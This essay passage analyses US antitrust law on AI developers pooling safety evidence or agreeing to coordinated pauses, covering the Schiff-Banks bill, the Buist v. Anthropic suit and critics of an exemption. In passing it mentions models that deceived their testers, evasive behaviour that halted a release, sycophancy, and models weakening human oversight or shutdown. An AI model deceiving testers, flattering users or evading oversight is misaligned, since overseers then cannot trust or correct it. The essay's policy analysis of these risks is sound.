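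In 1996 the US Justice Department and the FTC issued a more exact rule, which they withdrew in 2023. They said they would not normally challenge surveys of hospital prices and wages if a third party ran the survey, the data were more than three months old, each figure combined data from at least five hospitals, and no hospital supplied more than a quarter of the data behind any figure. Five developers contributing equally would just meet the requirements on number and share, but evidence three months old would come too late for many releases. Test results about deception reveal much less about a company's commercial plans than prices do, so a court would probably allow developers more freedom to share them.

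A plaintiff might still argue that the pool's members had silently agreed to delay whenever the pool produced a warning. Under Bell Atlantic v. Twombly (2007), plaintiffs need more than similar conduct by competitors, and it helps the companies if each had its own reason to delay. In the two-developer example, B has such a reason, because once a warning is on file it earns more by delaying than by launching, whatever A does. If the loss from launching against a warning were too small to make delay more profitable, the companies would delay only if something bound them both, and such an arrangement would create serious antitrust risk.

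Direct exchange is harder to judge. In Container, 18 makers of cardboard boxes told each other on request what they had last charged a particular customer. They hadn't agreed to stick to those prices, but the Court found that the exchange kept prices stable and was illegal. In Gypsum, it said that exchanging information isn't automatically unlawful and that legality depends largely on the structure of the industry and the nature of the information. In Todd v. Exxon (2001), a case about oil companies that compared salaries, a federal appeals court said that exchanges are more suspect when the information is current, specific and unavailable to the public.

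Useful safety evidence is all of those things, and frontier AI has few competitors. The subject matter favours the developers, though, because a finding that a training method produces deceptive models contains no information about future prices. But Felstead points out that access to a rival's unreleased model may let a company infer commercially sensitive facts, and that sharing launch dates or pricing plans could weaken competition without any formal agreement. He expects most exchanges of incident reports and most tests of each other's models to survive the rule of reason. Developers could improve their chances by removing launch dates and product plans before they share evidence.

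### Why a safety defence failed in 1978

Courts ordinarily treat an agreement among competitors to limit output as illegal per se, as the Supreme Court said in NCAA v. Board of Regents, a case about televised college football. The Court didn't apply that rule there because sports teams can't offer a contest without agreeing on some limits. Courts may also hesitate to apply the rule to a type of arrangement they have little experience with. AI developers could argue that courts have little experience with agreements on when to release models. The argument from the NCAA case is weak for them, since they plainly can sell models without such an agreement.

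Developers who avoid the per se rule might still lose in court. In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States, an association's code of ethics forbade its members to bid against one another on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings and bridges. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether this was true, and called the argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition was good for the public, so a defendant could argue that a restraint helped competition but not that competition was too dangerous.

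Developers who agreed to delay a model would probably argue that racing leads to unsafe releases, which is the engineers' argument applied to a larger danger. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had never bought anything from them. Felstead doubts that a company's chief lawyer would want to spend years in court testing this.

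The 1978 decision is much less of a threat to pooled evidence. Members can defend the pool without claiming that competition is dangerous. They can argue that a developer will sell a better product if it learns of a flaw and fixes it, and that benefit to competition counts under the rule of reason.

### Four versions of a coordinated pause

The most developed proposal for a joint delay is *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under this proposal, when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on that model and similar ones, and does not publish related research. Other developers hear of the failure and do the same. They resume once they have investigated the danger and met agreed safety thresholds. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, and Felstead's two papers assess each under Section 1.

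| Version | What obliges developers to pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nothing except public pressure | Little, because they have no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A contract among developers | High, with a real chance of per se treatment |
| Shared auditor | Separate contracts with the same auditor | Lower than for a direct contract, but still serious |
| Legal requirement | A statute or regulation | None for complying with it |

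Under a shared-auditor arrangement, each developer signs a contract with an auditor that tests all their models, and none signs one with a rival. Each developer promises to pause if its own model fails or if the auditor reports that another developer's model has failed. Felstead thinks that an independent auditor and objective tests would help the companies argue for the rule of reason. But he considers the arrangement close to a joint restriction of output, because one company's failure would still take another company's product off the market.

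Separate contracts have not always protected companies from antitrust liability. Toys "R" Us persuaded toy makers one at a time to limit what they sold to discount warehouse clubs, and each maker agreed on the understanding that its rivals would too. In 2000 a federal appeals court upheld the FTC's finding that the toy makers had in effect agreed with one another. The auditor's contracts would make such a finding easier, because they state that each developer's duty to pause depends on its rivals' results.

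The rule that one failure stops everyone can also stop safe models needlessly. Suppose the five developers in the earlier example have all built safe models, and each model has a 30% chance of wrongly failing its test. By the same arithmetic as in the unilateralist's curse, the chance of a general pause is 83%. If the auditor combined the five results first and called a pause only when most of them indicated danger, the chance would be 16%. A better test with a 2% rate of false alarms would lower the chance under the one-failure rule to about 10%. Under the rule of reason, a court would ask whether the companies could have protected the public with a smaller restraint, and combining the evidence first is an obvious candidate.

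Developers could also keep the auditor but drop the promise. The auditor would tell all its clients that an AI model had failed a test, and each client would decide what to do. This is pooling, and its legal risk is closer to that of the information sharing in Maple Flooring than to that of a pause. But a developer with a high tolerance for risk might still launch, as one did in the earlier model after a three-to-two finding of danger.

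Felstead notes that commitments, notices, verification and penalties for cheating would all make a pause more likely to work, but would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

### Evidence that fear of the law deters sharing

The most specific evidence concerns distillation, in which a company trains a model on the outputs of someone else's. Anthropic found Chinese laboratories using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models, according to a summary of the Schiff-Banks bill from Senator Adam Schiff's office. Signs of such a campaign, including network addresses and patterns of questions, may be spread across several companies, so each would benefit if they shared what they found.

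Chris Meserole, the executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, testified that members had needed to take "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discuss how to identify distillation, and that they had not discussed how to counter it. He also said that American models had once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months, and that distillation had helped cut the lead to four to six months.

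A Just Security essay reports that employees of leading developers often say in private that their companies' lawyers are a central reason for the lack of collaboration. A researcher who finds a flaw that may affect a competitor's model can't call a counterpart there until a lawyer has examined the facts. People at the Law Reform Institute wrote the essay, and they have a stake in its conclusion because they drafted a similar proposal in 2025 and advised the sponsors of the Schiff-Banks bill. Anthropic had also asked regulators to explain what safety coordination the law permits.

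In December 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their 2000 *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, which had been one source of reassurance for companies. The guidelines explained when the agencies would apply the rule of reason and created "safety zones" for collaborations whose members together held no more than 20% of a market, or that left at least three independent research efforts outside. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) reports that the agencies considered the guidelines outdated. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted against withdrawing them.

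A pool of the leading AI developers would almost certainly have been too large for either zone, so when the guidelines were withdrawn, the developers lost the general explanation but no safe harbour. The Forum's members signed their information-sharing agreement in March 2025, about three months after the withdrawal.

### Law and rivalry

Distillation is a useful test of how much antitrust law deters developers from sharing information, because competition gives them little reason to keep quiet about it. All the American developers lose when a foreign company copies their models by training on the outputs, and a developer that describes an attack on its systems reveals little about its own plans. If they still haven't discussed countermeasures with each other, fear of antitrust law is probably a large part of the reason.

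Antitrust risk is a less convincing explanation for a company's silence about its own failures. A developer whose model deceived its testers has to think about customers, lawsuits and regulators, and an antitrust exemption wouldn't protect it from any of them. Companies have also cooperated when they wanted to. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models in 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, although Congress had passed no exemption.

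Either antitrust caution or competitive self-interest could explain much of the record. Antitrust lawyers worry most about companies exchanging facts about unreleased products, which are also the facts that rivals least want to give away. A company that shares jailbreaks but says nothing about its next model could be following legal advice or protecting its lead. Just Security concedes that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may also play a part.

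A safe harbour would help to show whether antitrust law is the main obstacle, since sharing should increase afterwards if it is. Experience in cybersecurity suggests keeping expectations modest. In 2015, Congress gave companies an antitrust exemption for sharing information about cyber threats. The exemption stayed in place, yet the number of threat indicators shared through the federal government's automated system fell by more than 90% between 2020 and 2022, according to the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general. That system is only one channel, and much of the fall was linked to a single large contributor. Still, the decline shows that legal permission cannot sustain an exchange if participants lose their reasons to contribute.

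### Help from existing law

Federal agencies could reassure developers without waiting for Congress. In April 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC said in a joint statement that antitrust law should not be a "roadblock" to legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information. They reasoned that technical details of attacks are very different from prices or business plans. The same reasoning would apply to most evidence about jailbreaks or deceptive models, but less clearly to the capabilities of unreleased models.

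The two agencies opened an inquiry in February 2026 into whether and how to replace the withdrawn guidelines. RAND, the Competitive Enterprise Institute and others asked them to address AI safety. According to Just Security, the agencies had issued no guidance on AI by August. Antitrust experts were still asking for it in November. Guidance would tell companies how federal officials intend to enforce the law, but it wouldn't bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general, and a new administration could withdraw it.

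A company can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which officials say whether they currently intend to challenge it. The FTC offers advisory opinions. Both often take months, which is far too slow for a researcher who wants to warn a competitor about a dangerous flaw that afternoon. The delay would be less of a problem for a permanent pooling body, which could submit its rules once, before it began work, and then share individual findings under them. The Electric Power Research Institute did roughly this in 2000, when the Justice Department cleared its plan for energy companies to exchange cybersecurity information.

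The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers stronger protection. Courts judge joint research ventures carried out under a contract by the rule of reason instead of the per se rule. If the companies also notify the government, plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses, not three times as much. The act covers joint testing and "the collection, exchange, and analysis of research or production information". It doesn't protect agreements that restrict the marketing or distribution of members' products, so it wouldn't cover a pause.

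Just Security considers the act of little use for AI because urgent collaboration rarely begins with a formal contract. The objection is fair for researchers who want to call each other, but a pooling body would need a written agreement anyway. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers already have more room for joint safety work than the debate about a waiver suggests.

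### The Schiff-Banks bill

Agency guidance did not end companies' uncertainty about sharing cybersecurity information. In December 2015, 20 months after the joint statement, Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which included an antitrust exemption among its protections for companies that share information about cyber threats.

On 23 July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*. Members of both parties sponsored a companion bill in the House. The Senate bill would adapt the 2015 exemption to AI and extend it to agreements to delay.

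The bill lists six kinds of covered risk:

- A country such as China or Russia could steal, distil or weaponise a model in a way that significantly threatens national security.
- A model could substantially help someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
- A model could disrupt critical infrastructure seriously enough to affect security or public health.
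- A model could substantially reduce people's ability to oversee, control or shut it down.
- A model could improve itself, or other AI, in a way that creates a substantial risk of one of these harms.
- A model could be open to unauthorised access that creates such a risk or benefits a hostile country.

The item on oversight mentions deceptive and evasive activity, so it could cover the behaviour that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. The federal testing framework leaves that behaviour out. The item would probably not cover sycophancy, which OpenAI and Anthropic found in most of each other's models, unless the sycophancy weakened control of the model.

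The bill's first exemption lets companies exchange information and assistance about a covered risk without telling the government, but they still can't fix prices, divide markets, boycott anyone or exchange price and cost information. The second lets them agree to delay or limit the training, testing or release of AI if they first give the Justice Department written notice of the specific risk and the scope of the restriction.

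Under the second exemption, companies need only give notice in advance and don't have to wait for permission. The bill sets no maximum length for a delay. The notice stays confidential and exempt from public records requests, so customers might never learn why several companies postponed their models together.

A company must use what it receives for a security purpose and have reasonable internal controls against other uses. In court, the exemption is an affirmative defence, so the company must prove that it was more likely than not acting in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk. The U.S. Senate bill defines that phrase to allow only an insubstantial part of the conduct to serve other ends. This would be hard to show if an executive had written that a delay would also save the company money. Because the company must prove all this, it might still have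 to hand over documents and defend itself in a lawsuit.

Finally, the Attorney General could ask a court to stop the companies if they failed to prove their defence. Even if they proved it, a court could intervene if the Attorney General showed that their conduct was reasonably likely to increase covered risks overall. For instance, a pause among American developers might let a less careful foreign company take the lead.

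Schiff's office presents the bill mainly as a response to Chinese distillation. The office's summary lists sharing threat information as something companies can do, and mentions "coordinated action" only when explaining that they must notify the Justice Department first. The bill's supporters include Google and the advocacy group Encode AI. Congress had not enacted an exemption by mid-September, and companies were still seeking one in October.

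### Buist v. Anthropic

The dispute became much more public on 12 September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on developers to slow down together. He wrote that the government should at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis responded favourably the same day. Altman later said OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption before starting work.

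On 18 September four subscribers to AI services from Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google sued the companies in federal court in northern California. The plaintiffs in Buist v. Anthropic allege that the companies agreed to improve their competing products more slowly, which would give paying customers less for their money. They want treble damages, an injunction and a jury trial, and hope to represent paid subscribers across the country.

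The complaint relies on public statements and press reports, and has no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint describes an agreement that the companies "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", with Amodei's essay as the offer. The plaintiffs don't allege that the safety concerns are fake, and they accept that each company may slow down on its own or ask Congress for an exemption.

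To win, the plaintiffs must show that the companies agreed to something definite. Saying that the industry should slow down is very different from promising to stop particular work for a particular time. Lehane's remark about several weeks of joint work may help the plaintiffs more than the essay does, but the companies could have spent those weeks on safety standards that the law allows. The plaintiffs must also show that subscribers lost something, but OpenAI launched several new models that same month.

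Public invitations to cooperate can still be risky. In 2006 the FTC charged Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, with using a call with investors to invite its only rival to end a price war. The FTC did not allege that the rival had accepted. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic said it would expect to pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. That statement has a similar form, although it concerns safety rather than prices.

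The lawsuit may discourage companies from asking what the law permits. Stan reports that the complaint uses Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and their decision to go ahead as evidence of intent. Lawyers may therefore advise other executives not to raise the question in public. As of 3 October the court had not certified a class (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*), so the case was still at an early stage.

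### The case against an exemption

Opponents argue that a joint slowdown could raise developers' profits even if none of their models were dangerous, because developers spend enormous sums trying to outdo one another. Their willingness to slow down together is therefore weak evidence of real danger. The leader gains most from a pause that preserves everyone's position. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company was winning the race when he proposed to slow it, and questions whether the industry should police itself at all.

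Three days after the essay appeared, FTC chair Ferguson, speaking for himself, said that companies asking for new regulation together with an antitrust exemption set off all his alarm bells (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Regulation would make it harder for newcomers to enter the market, and the exemption would let established companies stop competing with one another. In October the administration called the exemption bid "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

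Opposition also comes from outside the administration. Senator Josh Hawley, who wants compulsory testing of advanced models, said there was "no world" in which he would grant the exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose using another structure for safety talks until Washington has better leadership.

In two past cases, discussions that could have protected the public gave competitors a chance to agree to do less. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of using an agreement to share pollution-control technology to delay installing it. The carmakers settled without admitting guilt. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. The Commission accepted some of the companies' technical cooperation,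 such as a standard filler neck for the exhaust-cleaning fluid.

In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts about an exemption. Most opposed one but saw value in agency guidance. One noted a long history of industries using safety to justify standards that harmed competition. Another preferred guidance because officials can revise it when technology changes, whereas a statute might soon be out of date. The same expert warned that letting agencies trade competition against safety would arguably conflict with *Professional Engineers* and could invite similar claims for other social goals. At least one was open to an exemption for explicit coordination. The Chamber didn't publish a count, and its panel was not a representative sample of antitrust lawyers.

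Supporters can reply that guidance leaves companies exposed to private lawsuits, and Buist shows that this risk is more than theoretical. But most of the objections are to joint delays, and they apply much less strongly to a body that tells developers how many recent models have deceived their testers. Congress could give a pool most of the legal certainty it needs by passing the bill's exemption for sharing information without the one for delays.

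Even then, some care is needed, because the carmakers' arrangement also began as sharing. If the safety staff of five developers met regularly, they might learn that nobody planned to launch before March, and relax. Trade associations commonly reduce this danger by having an antitrust lawyer attend meetings and stop any discussion of commercial plans. A pooling body could go further and collect each company's evidence separately, so the competitors never had to meet.
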